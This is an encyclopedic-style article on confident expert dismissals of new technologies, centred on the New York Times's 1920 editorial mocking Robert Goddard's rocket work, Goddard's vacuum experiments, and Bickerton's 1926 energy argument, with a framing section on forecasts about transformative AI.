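# Early expert dismissals of transformative technologies: Goddard's rockets and the record of confident scepticism

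## What an expert dismissal is, and what it can be wrong about

On 13 January 1920 an editorial writer at the New York Times wrote that Robert Goddard, an American physicist who had calculated that a rocket could reach the Moon, seemed "to lack the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". The paper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, while the Apollo 11 astronauts were on their way to the Moon. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, the correction ended, "The Times regrets the error."

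An expert dismissal is a confident public statement, by someone with scientific standing or by a newspaper relying on science, that a proposed technology will not work, will not come soon or will not matter. The 1920 remark about Goddard's rockets is probably the best-known example. Scientists and journalists made similar statements about aeroplanes, atomic energy and artificial intelligence (AI). They also dismissed many technologies that never worked, but those dismissals get much less attention. How far to trust an expert's dismissal depends on both the dismissals that proved wrong and those that proved right.

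The definition excludes private doubts and hedged ones. A physicist who says "I'd want to see it fly first" is only asking for evidence. Moral objections are excluded too, since a person can think a weapon wicked and still expect it to work. Some statements are borderline. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes a colleague, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who calls it "completely baseless" to claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030. Taken literally, this is a complaint about evidence, and a baseless prediction can still come true. But most listeners will hear "this won't happen", so for them it works as a dismissal. Hattiangadi's reason is that nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to carry out to build a machine smarter than people. Häggström replies that the same reasoning would count against every future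 invention, because nobody can spell out the workings of any technology before inventing it.

### Three things a dismissal can deny

A critic may deny that anyone can do the thing at all (a feasibility claim), that anyone will do it by a certain time (a timing claim), or that it would repay its cost or have large effects (a worth claim). Take the idea of a cable stretching from the ground into orbit, with lifts climbing up and down it. Three invented critics might say:

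- Feasibility: "No material can bear the weight of a cable that long, so it will never exist."
- Timing: "Perhaps one day, but nobody now living will ride on it."
- Worth: "Build it if you like. Rockets will still be cheaper."

Suppose engineers open such a cable 150 years from now, and it always loses money because rockets are cheaper. The first critic was wrong and the other two were right. Real critics tend to combine these claims, so a single sentence can be partly right and partly wrong. Someone who told today's investors "it's impossible, so keep your money" would have been wrong about the physics but given them good advice.

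The claims also differ in what it takes to refute them. One working cable refutes the feasibility claim. Failed attempts, however many, never quite establish it. For that, the critic needs an impossibility argument, which is an argument from physical law or calculation that nobody can do the thing. A timing claim can't be judged right or wrong unless it includes a date.

Claims about a technology's worth are the hardest to settle, because the answer depends on how long one waits. In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) dates the first use of steam power at scale to 1712, when steam engines pumped water out of coal mines. More than fifty years passed before a much more efficient engine could drive machinery in general and free weaving factories from the banks of fast rivers. A critic who said the early engine was useful for little besides draining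 mines would have been right for half a century, but badly wrong once the later engine arrived.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, once mixed the claims in a remark about the danger of AI turning evil. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes Ng in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as comparing work on that danger to work on overpopulation on Mars. Ng thought such an AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, too far off for productive work now. He more or less left feasibility unchallenged. His timing claim gives no date, and his worth claim concerns the value of safety work, not of AI itself. Karnofsky allowed that Ng might be right about certain kinds of AI but had found no systematic argument for such long delays. He put the chance of AI with enormous consequences arriving within twenty years at 10% or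 more. His forecast is much more precise than Ng's remark but still hard to score, since a 10% chance is compatible with either outcome.

All three claims appear in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections to worrying about advanced AI. It lists "Superintelligence is Impossible" (superintelligence being AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task) under technical objections, and "Too Far" and "Something Else is More Important" under priorities. The last, like Ng's remark, is a judgement about where to spend effort, and a person could hold it while expecting superintelligence to arrive.

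Claims about timing can be ambiguous in another way, because a technology can work long before it changes much. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. In one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless someone reformed them. So a doctor who says "AI will not cure most diseases this decade" may be making a claim about AI's abilities or about the speed of trials, and a better AI system would be evidence against only the first.

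Dan Williams, who writes the newsletter Conspicuous Cognition, draws a related distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He separates the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change, and argues that the strongest sceptical arguments apply only to speed and scale, which are roughly timing and worth in the terms used above.

### Who is speaking

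The term "expert dismissal" uses "expert" loosely, to cover at least three kinds of speaker: a specialist in the field, an eminent scientist from another field, and an editorial writer. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne sets a stricter standard, under which people are experts in a field only if they have enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to evaluate that evidence well. A professorship or a famous name is a mark of social standing, which is different from expertise. Experts by this standard can still be wrong. Ballantyne counts Isaac Newton as an expert on the physics of his day even though many of his views were mistaken.

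A specialist meets this standard for at least part of the question, while an eminent outsider has met it in a different field. Ballantyne calls judging confidently outside one's own field epistemic trespassing. The leading example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Researchers ran studies and found no such effects. Pauling's mistake was one of enthusiasm, and an outsider's overconfidence can lead to belief as easily as to dismissal.

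An editorial writer usually lacks both the evidence and the skills to judge a scientific claim, and relies on the scientific authority of others. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, treat the untrained novice and the expert working outside their field as two forms of the same problem. Readers may find a newspaper's dismissal harder to check. The 1920 piece on Goddard was unsigned, according to Wooster Physicists' *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, so readers could not check what its writer knew about rockets.

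One remedy is the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's guideline, reported in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022), that outsiders should qualify what they say when listeners are likely to take it for expert testimony. An eminent scientist who followed this advice would rarely produce an expert dismissal, because the qualified claim would no longer be confident.

Predictions about technology are usually what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, ones that need evidence or skills from two or more fields, so a single specialist's word is often not enough. Materials scientists can judge whether a space elevator's cable can bear its own weight. But when the elevator will open also depends on money and politics, and whether it will pay for itself also depends on what people want to send up. A materials scientist who predicts whether it will pay for itself is close to trespassing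 on other fields, perhaps without noticing. Similarly, Brooks is a specialist in robotics and AI, but the claim that all new technologies take decades of sustained effort to become practical is about the history of technology. Brooks's standing as a roboticist adds little support to that claim, which has to be judged on historical cases that anyone can check.

A technology can also be so new that its only specialists are the few people trying to build it, who know the most about it but also have the strongest reasons to hope it will work.

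### Terms for weighing the record

A base rate is the share of all comparable cases in which something happens. For expert dismissals, the relevant base rate is the share of dismissed technologies that later worked. Calculating it requires counting the dismissed technologies that failed as well as those that worked.

"Comparable" is the difficult word in that definition. Karnofsky notes that two changes of the very largest kind, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, fall within the last 10,000 years or so, one of them within roughly the last 300, and concludes that it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented or impossible. Williams, reviewing the case for scepticism, uses the same kind of history to stress that such changes are rare, so a claim that one is a few years away needs extraordinary evidence. The two positions are compatible. Two events in 10,000 years give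 about a 1 in 250 chance for any twenty-year period, while one event in 300 years gives about 1 in 15. The second figure is about seventeen times the first entirely because the counting starts at a different point.

Selection bias distorts the record of expert dismissals, because people remember cases for how they turned out. Journalists still mark the anniversary of the Goddard editorial, as in Astronomy's *Jan. 13, 1920* (2026), because rockets went to the Moon. If another editorial that week had mocked a perpetual-motion machine, the paper would never have had to print a correction and nobody would look the piece up now. Most famous dismissals are therefore wrong ones, however many dismissals were wrong overall. Selection bias can also favour optimists. Karnofsky worried that researchers who answer surveys about when advanced AI will arrive may be unusually enthusiastic about it, which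 would make the average forecast earlier.

An existence proof is something already in the world that does what the sceptic calls impossible. Birds are heavier than air and they fly, so heavier-than-air flight is possible. The proof establishes only feasibility. Birds flew for many millions of years before people did, and watching them could not show anyone when a machine would carry passengers or whether passengers would pay to fly. Even on feasibility the proof is narrower than it looks, because a sceptic can answer that muscle and feathers can do what metal and engines cannot. For AI, the obvious candidate is the human brain. Williams thinks a responsible sceptic does not assume that human abilities rest on mysterious mechanisms that machines could never replicate, even in principle. A sceptic who accepts this can no longer claim that AI is impossible in general, and has to argue about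 particular methods, timing or worth.

Transformative AI is Karnofsky's term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. Because that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with three conditions, any one of which is enough:

- AI could do, without human help, all the necessary work of scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
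- AI could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned more than half its wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself.

Transformative AI doesn't have to be conscious or have every human ability. *AI Risk Skepticism* also lists the objection "AI Can't be Conscious", which could be true without affecting whether transformative AI arrives.

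Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Part of the difficulty may be that writers use "transformative" for changes of very different magnitude. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal" technologies. A critic who expects AI to matter about as much as the internet is predicting a very large change, but may by Karnofsky's standard still be denying that AI will be transformative. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AI will be transformative while expecting the same effects from it.

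### What a mistake costs

Wrongly dismissing a technology leaves people unprepared for it, and the form of the mistake affects how unprepared they are. Officials who believe a technology is impossible will make no plans for it, while those who expect it forty years too late may have some. Wrongly believing in a technology wastes money and attention, and some of the waste falls on people who never believed in it. Ballantyne notes that vitamin manufacturers made fortunes in Pauling's case, and genuine experts in such cases may have to spend their own time and resources refuting the claims.

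The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early on AI may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) focuses more on the danger of waiting. It argues that too high a standard of evidence leads regulators to neglect some risks systematically, and points to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for evidence-based policy served to delay regulation and protect industry. A request for more evidence is not a dismissal by the definition above, but in those debates it could have much the same effect.

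*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on hype among AI researchers, raises the opposite worry. It argues that many descriptions and promises of AI systems lacked both empirical proof and a sound conceptual basis, at a time when AI was receiving a significant share of investment.

The two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm, so it can make sense to prepare for something that probably won't happen. Karnofsky's estimate of 10% or more was an important part of the case for making the risks of advanced AI a major priority at Open Philanthropy in 2016. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because almost any bold proposal has an advocate who would put its chances at one in ten, and nobody can prepare for all of them.

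## Goddard's Moon rocket and its reception, 1919 to 1945

In December 1919, the Smithsonian Institution, which had given Robert Goddard a $5,000 grant, published his paper *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*. He backed his proposal with measurements from several years of firing small engines at Clark University in Worcester, Massachusetts. His modest aim was to send instruments by rocket above about 20 miles, the limit for balloons, where nobody had a way to measure the temperature, density or composition of the air. The paper mentions the Moon only near the end of its 69 pages.

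### What Goddard had measured

Ordinary rockets of the time were very inefficient. Goddard fired two kinds of powder rocket against a heavy pendulum and used the swing to calculate the speed of the exhaust gas. It was about 1,000 feet per second, which meant that only about 2% of the heat in the powder had become motion of the exhaust. Goddard used "efficiency" to mean this percentage.

He then changed three things. He used smokeless powder, which gave about twice as much heat per gram, and a strong steel chamber, which allowed higher pressures. He also added a smooth, tapered nozzle like those in the steam turbines of the Swedish engineer Gustaf de Laval. Hot gas in a closed chamber presses in every direction, but as it expands along a widening nozzle it cools, and the energy it loses as heat turns into speed in one direction. In the best shots, the efficiency passed 64% and the exhaust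 speed reached 7,987 feet per second. Goddard pointed out that a diesel engine's efficiency was about 40%.

The starting mass a rocket needs grows exponentially as its exhaust speed falls. Goddard calculated that a rocket weighing 9.8 pounds at the start, with an effective exhaust speed of 7,000 feet per second, could lift one pound to a height of 232 miles. At half that exhaust speed, the rocket would have to weigh nearly 90 pounds. A bundle of ordinary ship's rockets would need a starting mass more than six times that of the Earth to do the same.

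All this assumed that the engine would work where there was no air. Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, implied that it would work to some extent. But Goddard thought it "by no means self-evident" that the air had played no part in the recoil he had measured. When dynamite explodes on an iron plate, he noted, some of the force that bends the plate may come from the gas pushing against the air above it. If half of his engine's recoil came from pushing against the air, only half would remain in space. He had to measure how much recoil the engine would produce without air.

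To test thrust in a near vacuum, Goddard hung a steel rocket chamber in a pipe at the top of a tank about ten feet high and pumped out the air until the pressure was between a hundredth and a fifteen-hundredth of normal. He then fired the powder with an electric current. The chamber jumped, and a stylus attached to it recorded the movement on smoked glass. Gas might bounce off the bottom of the tank and push the chamber upwards, which would look like thrust, so Goddard half filled the tank with coils and discs of wire fencing to break up the jet. He also checked the results in a second tank, where the gas ran round a loop of pipe until friction slowed it. Using a small meter, he found that the rebound was much less than 1% of the chamber's momentum. The exhaust speeds tended to be higher in a vacuum than in air, by 22% with one combination of powder and nozzle. Goddard wasn't sure why, but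 he suggested that the powder ignited differently or that air in the nozzle had been disturbing the jet.

Near the end of the report, Goddard calculated that a rocket would need a starting weight of about 602 pounds for every pound that escaped the Earth's gravity. So that observers could tell it had escaped, he suggested aiming it at the dark face of a new Moon, with a charge of flash powder that would go off on impact. To find the size of the charge, he set off tiny samples in evacuated tubes at night, and could still see the flash from 0.0029 grams at 2.24 miles. The Moon is about 98,000 times as far away, and brightness falls with the square of distance, so a flash visible to the naked eye would need nearly ten billion times as much powder, or about 28 tonnes. A telescope one foot across gathers some 23,000 times as much light as a pupil two millimetres wide, which reduces the charge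 to 2.67 pounds. Goddard multiplied this by four to allow for the container and the last stage of the rocket, then by 602, and arrived at 3.2 tons for the whole rocket. A "strikingly visible" flash would take a rocket of 16.6 tons. He added that the plan was "not of obvious scientific importance".

A careful critic could have found weak points in Goddard's plan. A new Moon rises and sets with the Sun, so astronomers would have had to look for the flash in a daytime sky or wait for a thin crescent. The weight of the engine was a more serious problem. Even with all the spare metal cut away, Goddard's steel chamber would have weighed at least 120 times as much as the charge it fired. He planned to feed in one charge after another, as in a machine gun, so that powder would make up most of the rocket's weight. He considered this reloading "self-evidently operative" and saw no need to test it before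 sending in his manuscript in 1916, though notes he added in 1919 mention lighter chambers and a mechanism that had fired a few cartridges. He concluded that his theory and experiments "together settle all points that could seriously be questioned", a claim that proved too strong over the next two years.

### The editorial, sentence by sentence

The Smithsonian issued a press release about the report on 11 January 1920, an unusual step for a technical paper. According to Clark University's *Goddard in the Press*, the publicist ended the release with the flash powder, calling a successful trial "the first actual contact between one planet and another". The New York Times ran its editorial, "A Severe Strain on Credulity", two days later. The writer mentions checking "the dispatch" about Goddard's plans but shows no sign of having seen the report, which devotes about 16 pages to the vacuum tests.

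Most accounts quote only a sentence or two of the editorial. *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums* reprints all 16 sentences, and the first is praise. The writer calls Goddard's multiple-charge rocket "a practicable, and therefore promising device" for reaching the top of the atmosphere. The second sentence grants that it could carry instruments and that parachutes could bring them down. Sentences three to five reasonably object that the parachutes would drift, so the instruments would not land where they started. The spent rocket would return to its starting point only with amazing aim and in still air, which might put a bystander at risk. Goddard had thought about drift too, and wanted a parachute small enough to bring the instruments down quickly.

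In the sixth sentence the writer turns to the Moon, begins to doubt the plan, and checks whether the Smithsonian is really behind it. It is, so the writer resolves to do no more than doubt. The writer then objects that once the rocket has left the air, the explosion of its remaining charges would neither accelerate its flight nor maintain it. To claim otherwise is to deny "a fundamental law of dynamics", which the writer says only Einstein and a "chosen dozen" are licensed to do. The tenth and eleventh sentences, the ones usually quoted, say that it would be absurd to suggest that a professor doesn't know that a rocket needs "something better than a vacuum against which to react", and that he only seems not to know it.

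In sentences twelve to fourteen, the writer accuses Jules Verne of the same slip. Verne's travellers, stuck in orbit near the Moon, get free by setting off an explosion "rocket fashion". The writer says that this would have had no effect, and that a novelist may take such liberties but a scientist may not. Verne was in fact right, because the explosion would have changed the travellers' course.

The last two sentences of the Times piece get much less attention. The writer calls it "a thinkable possibility" that the rocket could gain enough speed before leaving the atmosphere, and says that if its aim is also good enough, "it may reach the moon". The writer adds that a flash visible from Earth "will be believed when it is done". The Times claimed that a rocket can't speed up in a vacuum, but it never said that one couldn't reach the Moon, and it only demanded evidence of the flash.

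### Why a rocket can speed up in a vacuum

Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, and the total momentum of a group of objects stays the same unless something outside the group pushes on them. A rocket at rest in empty space, far from any planet, has zero momentum. If it fires a third of its mass backwards at 7,000 feet per second, the other two-thirds must carry the same amount of momentum forwards to keep the total at zero. That part has twice the mass, so it moves at half the speed, 3,500 feet per second.

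Goddard used these figures in the 1919 report as a rough check on his longer calculations. Each time the rocket fires a third of its remaining mass in the same way, it gains another 3,500 feet per second. After four shots, about a fifth of the original mass is moving at 14,000 feet per second, fast enough to rise about 580 miles above the Earth's surface if there were no air resistance.

All of this speed comes from the gas inside the chamber, which presses on the closed front end but has no wall to press on at the open rear. The rocket does not need outside air to push against.

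The same accounting, done for small puffs of gas and with air resistance and gravity added, gives Goddard's equation of motion:

c(1 − k) dm = (M − m) dv + [R + g(M − m)] dt

On the left is the momentum that the rocket gets from throwing out a small mass dm, where c is the exhaust speed and k is the fraction of that mass that is only discarded casing. On the right is where the momentum goes. Some of it raises the speed, v, of the remaining mass, M − m. The rest goes on overcoming air resistance, R, and gravity, g, during the short time dt. Air appears only in R, as a cost. Take the air away and R becomes zero, which leaves more for speed. (With gravity gone as well, adding up the steps gives the rocket equation, which links the total gain in speed to the exhaust speed and the ratio of starting mass to final mass.)

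Rockets therefore work because of the law that the editorial writer accused Goddard of denying. The same law rules out an engine that expels nothing, such as the EmDrive, a sealed microwave chamber whose backers claimed it produced thrust.

The mistake looks stranger because the writer conceded that a rocket might reach the Moon without accelerating in space. Such a rocket would have to reach close to seven miles per second while still in the air, where resistance rises steeply with speed. Goddard's plan was easier, because the rocket would go slowly through the thick air and do most of its accelerating above it. The writer also doubted that the engine would work in a vacuum, which Goddard had already shown, and called the multiple-charge rocket practicable, though it never got anywhere near the top of the atmosphere.

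### Other reactions, and the replies

According to American Heritage's *God Pity A One-Dream Man* (2025), responsible scientists as well as laymen still shared the editorial's belief that rockets needed air behind them to push against. But the editorial was not typical of the coverage. Most newspapers treated the idea of spaceflight with intense curiosity, according to Smithsonian magazine, while others were amused and ran cartoons.

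Many other reports exaggerated Goddard's plans. The San Francisco Examiner ran the headline "Savant Invents Rocket Which Will Hit Moon". In April the National Geographic falsely announced that Goddard would test his apparatus that summer. Some of the scepticism was a response to stories like these. A writer at the New York Herald asked how anyone could believe that a rocket would cross the millions of miles between two planets, which Goddard had not proposed in his report. Clark University finds it hard to disagree with the writer, who was reacting to distortions. In London the Daily Mail ran an article called "Hitting the Man in the Moon". According to Clark University, astronomers and physicists gave their own speculations in it.

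Rear Admiral William Sims, who had commanded American naval forces in Europe during the First World War, defended the physics in a letter to the Times, which Launius and Coopersmith quote in *Goddard and the 1920s space craze*. Sims described how a professor at the Naval Academy had hung a large water bottle on its side from the lecture-room ceiling and pulled out the cork, and the bottle had recoiled several inches. The professor explained that a gun would kick even in a vacuum, and that a rocket's thrust is "nothing but a continuous 'kick'". Sims concluded that Verne was right and the newspaper wrong. The explanation is correct, but the demonstration was not done in a vacuum, so a sceptic could have objected that the bottle was pushing on the air, an objection Goddard had already answered with his tank experiments.

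Goddard avoided reporters at first. He gave one from the Boston Herald a copy of the report and said that it told the whole story. His fullest answer came a year later in *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (Goddard, 1921), a letter to Scientific American dated 12 January and printed on 26 February. He answered the vacuum objection in a few lines, saying that the recoil was greater at one fifteen-hundredth of normal pressure than in ordinary air. Most of the letter answers a different critic, a Mr Morrell, who had written in the London Graphic that the rocket would glow red-hot for most of the first hundred miles. Goddard replied that it would stay below 2,000 feet per second for the first 20 miles, where the air is thick, and would not reach 6.4 miles per second until it was more than 700 miles up. Morrell had also doubted that instruments could survive the fall. Goddard cited a 1904 balloon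 flight at St Louis, after which the instruments had fallen 10.4 miles without a parachute and were undamaged. He answered the objection that nobody could aim at a moving Moon by saying that astronomers knew its motion well enough to predict eclipses years ahead, and that small sideways bursts could correct the rocket's course.

Goddard was much less convincing about the purpose of a Moon shot. He said the question people had discussed most was what value it would have, even if it was physically possible. He responded by hinting at further principles, which he would keep confidential for now, and by promising results "sufficiently sensational to satisfy anyone", which sceptics had no way to check.

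The letter also suggests that Goddard had not faced a year of universal mockery. He wrote that, apart from the Graphic article, "there has been little published criticism", and he mentioned "widespread interest". He may have been playing down the criticism, since he also complained of people who called it absurd to expect motion "by reaction against nothing".

The Times's 1969 correction quoted the two famous sentences but left out the concession that a rocket might reach the Moon. Gruntman, in *Robert H. Goddard Story*, also objects to the correction's wording. It said that "further investigation and experimentation" had confirmed Newton's findings and that it was "now definitely established" that a rocket can work in a vacuum. A reader could easily conclude that the question was still open in 1920. By then Newton's law was more than two centuries old, and Goddard had finished the experiments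 in his manuscript more than three years earlier.

### Liquid fuel, and the flight nobody heard about

Goddard's 1919 report, which newspapers mocked, is about powder rockets and never mentions passengers. In a note at the back, Goddard observes that hydrogen and oxygen give more heat for their mass than any other chemical combination, and that their use would have several advantages "except for difficulties of application". Many people now remember him for the first liquid-fuel rocket and can easily assume that the newspapers were laughing at that. Some articles marking the centenary of its flight in 2026 encourage the mistake. Launius and Coopersmith, for example, describe the 1919 report as an account of work on liquid-fuelled rockets that might carry people to the Moon.

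Goddard turned to liquid propellants in 1921 because the multiple-charge rocket had failed. Invention & Technology's *The Rocket Man* describes a loading mechanism that kept jamming, warping, blowing up or failing to work. Nils Riffolt, Goddard's mechanic, recalled that after a while they knew they were "running down rabbit trails". Piping two liquids into a chamber was mechanically simpler, and the liquids held far more energy per pound.

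On 16 March 1926, Goddard launched a rocket burning petrol and liquid oxygen from a relative's farm in Auburn, Massachusetts. It rose 41 feet and landed 184 feet away after two and a half seconds. Goddard asked the Smithsonian not to announce the flight, and it stayed out of the newspapers until he first described it in print in 1936. The ridicule of 1920 could not have been aimed at this rocket, because it came six years before the flight.

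The press noticed Goddard's test of 17 July 1929. The rocket was 11½ feet long and carried a barometer, a thermometer and a camera. It climbed about 90 feet, its parachute failed to open, and it hit the ground with an explosion that brought police, two ambulances and reporters in search of a crashed aeroplane. A local newspaper ran the headline "Moon rocket misses target by 238,799½ miles". Both the Davidson Institute's *134 years since the birth of Robert Goddard* and Mass Moments give that figure, but Mass Moments dates the test to 1920, which makes the headline look like part of the earlier row. The New York Times was more respectful this time. Its headline the next day was "Meteor-like rocket startles Worcester", as listed in Rare Newspapers' *Robert Goddard...early rockets*.

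### Did ridicule slow rocketry down?

In a common account, the editorial made Goddard secretive, and his secrecy led to years of lost progress. StarDate attributes his secrecy partly to the Times. Gruntman thinks attacks by the Times and other papers made him secretive, and that this hurt American rocketry.

But Goddard was secretive long before 1920. He had told people only that his rockets were for research on the upper atmosphere, and he published the 1919 report reluctantly, after the head of his department pressed him to. In January 1918, two years before the Times wrote about him, he wrote an essay about how humanity might leave for another star when the Sun grew cold. According to American Heritage, he sealed it in an envelope labelled "Special Formulae for Silvering Mirrors" and left it in a friend's safe.

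After 1920 Goddard seems to have worried about rivals at least as much as about mockery. Hermann Oberth, a rocket theorist in Germany, wrote in 1922 to ask him to share his research. The request unnerved Goddard, and when Oberth's book came out the next year, he suspected theft. When he asked the Smithsonian to keep quiet about the 1926 flight, he cited strong German interest in rockets. He already hid his papers before he was ridiculed, but the ridicule probably made him warier still, as Frank Winter, a former Smithsonian curator, argues in Air & Space's *Robert Goddard Was the Father of American Rocketry*.

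The clearest sign that publicity cost Goddard money is small. In early 1924, Clark University reports, the Smithsonian gave him $500 on the promise that he would "cease generating moonship fantasies" in the press. Publicity also brought him money. The aviator Charles Lindbergh read about Goddard's 1929 rocket test in the New York Times, went to see him, and persuaded the financier Daniel Guggenheim to promise $100,000 over four years. Launius and Coopersmith put the Guggenheim money at $183,500, which presumably includes later grants. American Heritage counts $209,940 from all sources between 1917 and 1941, more than any other American scientist received for a single project before the Second World War. Goddard was certainly short of money in the early 1920s, but over his whole career he was better funded than his peers, and the largest sum came through newspaper coverage. By the mid-1930s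 Time was calling him the "foremost U. S. rocketeer".

The case against Goddard's secrecy itself is stronger. In 1936 Frank Malina, a student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), visited Goddard's workshop in New Mexico. Goddard was polite but showed him only some hardware, and explained afterwards that he could not hand over years of unfinished work for a student's thesis. Malina's adviser, the leading aerodynamics expert Theodore von Kármán, later objected that a researcher working in secret could take a wrong turn "and never know it".

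There are signs that this happened. The NASA historian J. D. Hunley, quoted in Invention & Technology, criticises Goddard for changing several parts of a rocket between tests, so that he could not tell which change had made the difference. After a failure in 1931 he altered the fuel flow, the chamber, the cooling, the parachute release, the fuel tank and the rocket's length all at once. He also persisted for years in cooling the chamber by spraying a film of liquid inside it, though his chambers kept burning through. Decades earlier he had thought of running the fuel between double walls, which is how the Germans later cooled the V-2 missile, but he never used the idea, and a colleague might well have asked him why.

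Winter compares Goddard's results with those of the German army, whose rocket programme began in 1929. The table gives Winter's figures, except for the height reached by the V-2, which comes from Invention & Technology. Goddard's best thrust and best height come from different rockets.

| Rocket | Greatest thrust (pounds) | Greatest height (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Goddard's best | 985 (1941) | 1.7 (1937) |
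| German A-2 (1934) | about 600 | 2.3 |
| German A-5 (by 1941) | 3,305 | 7.5 |
| German A-4, or V-2 | about 55,000 | 68 |

When the A-2 flew, Goddard's highest flight had reached only 2,000 feet. Wernher von Braun, the technical director of the German programme, later wrote that "until 1936, Goddard was ahead of us all". That may be true of some of Goddard's designs, but German rockets had flown higher than his by 1934.

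Secrecy can't explain most of the gap between Goddard's rockets and Germany's. The Germans worked in secret too, but with hundreds or thousands of specialists, and the Nazi government spent several billion dollars on rockets, roughly ten thousand times what Goddard had. In the United States nobody offered money on that scale. Goddard wrote in 1944 that the country had had no need for long-range rockets in 1940. Had he been more open, Caltech's group might have made faster early progress and he might have stopped burning through combustion chambers, but he probably still wouldn't have built anything like a V-2.

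Writers still disagree about how much the Germans took from Goddard. He examined captured V-2 parts in 1945 and believed that they had copied his work. American Heritage considers the general design the same and thinks the Germans may have borrowed from his patents. Goddard's rockets and the V-2 both used liquid oxygen, turbine-driven pumps, and gyroscope-controlled exhaust vanes. Air & Space disagrees, arguing that Goddard built light rockets to go straight up, while the Germans built a heavy missile to carry a ton of explosive over a long distance and had no need to copy him. Similar parts are weak evidence of copying, because engineers facing the same problems often reach the same solutions.

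His indirect influence is easier to trace. Gizmodo argues that modern rocketry descends mainly from the German and American amateur rocket societies and only tangentially from Goddard, but adds that those amateurs had been trying to duplicate his work. Smithsonian magazine cites a survey of more than 3,000 science fiction stories in which only about five space stories from before 1920 used rockets, compared with 169 magazine stories in the ten years from 1926. Winter thinks Goddard's greatest influence may have been introducing the public to the idea of a space rocket, which happened mostly through the newspaper coverage he so disliked.

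## Calculations against space rockets and long-range missiles, 1926 to 1957

In 1926 Alexander Bickerton, a New Zealand astronomer in his eighties, published a short calculation that he thought ruled out sending anything to the Moon. His objection was about energy, and his figures were right, whereas the New York Times had misunderstood recoil when it mocked Goddard in 1920. Darling, in *Bickerton, Alexander William (1842–1929)*, describes him as somewhat eccentric and says he had proposed that the planets formed when another star grazed the Sun.

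Bickerton wrote that a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles per second to escape the Earth's gravity. At that speed, each gram has 15,180 calories of kinetic energy. Nitroglycerine, which he called "our most violent explosive", gives less than 1,500 calories per gram. Even with nothing to carry, the explosive would have only a tenth of the energy it needed to escape, so he judged the proposal "basically impossible". He was arguing that it was impossible in principle, so better engineering could not have answered his objection.

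Bickerton's argument fails because the fuel doesn't have to escape the Earth with the payload. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions*, a reprint of a chapter from 1962, points out that a rocket can burn all its fuel fairly close to the Earth, as long as the payload gets the energy. When the Soviet probe Lunik II hit the Moon in 1959, most of its several hundred tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen had stayed near Russia, and only half a ton reached the Moon. Clarke also notes that kerosene and oxygen hold much more energy per gram than nitroglycerine, which is violent only because it releases its energy so fast. But even hydrogen burning in oxygen gives only about 3,200 calories per gram of the mixture, and every Moon rocket so far has used fuel that fails Bickerton's test.

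Bickerton wrote of "shooting at the moon", and the editor of the reprint thinks he had a giant cannon in mind. His argument is somewhat better against a cannon, because the gas has to keep up with the shell to keep pushing it. A rocket carries its fuel and can keep accelerating until it is much faster than its own exhaust.

### The rocket equation

How much fuel a rocket needs depends on the speed it has to gain and the speed of its exhaust. With gravity and air resistance left out, the rocket equation is

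v = c ln(m₀/m₁)

Here v is the gain in speed, c is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass at the start, m₁ is the mass once the fuel has gone, and ln is the natural logarithm. Turned round, it gives the mass ratio:

m₀/m₁ = e^(v/c), where e is about 2.718

A rocket must start at 2.7 times its final mass to gain as much speed as its exhaust has, 7.4 times to gain twice that speed, and 20 times to gain three times that speed. The ratio multiplies by 2.7 at each step because the rocket must also accelerate the fuel it will burn later.

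Bickerton's nitroglycerine held 1,500 calories per gram, or about 6,280 joules. If an engine could turn all that energy into motion of the exhaust, the exhaust would leave at about 3.5 kilometres per second. Escape speed, about 11.3 kilometres per second, is 3.18 times as fast, so by the rocket equation the rocket's starting mass would have to be e^3.18, or about 24, times its final mass. A rocket of 24 kilograms, 23 of them nitroglycerine, could therefore send one kilogram away from the Earth.

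Clarke's estimate in reply to Bickerton was too low. He wrote that launching a pound of payload would take "at least ten pounds" of nitroglycerine, and that the weight of tanks and engines would make the true figure much higher. Ten pounds contains enough energy, but the exhaust carries some of it away. In the 24-to-1 rocket, the payload gets about 44% of the energy and the exhaust gets the rest. The ratio would be 24 even if the tanks and engines weighed nothing.

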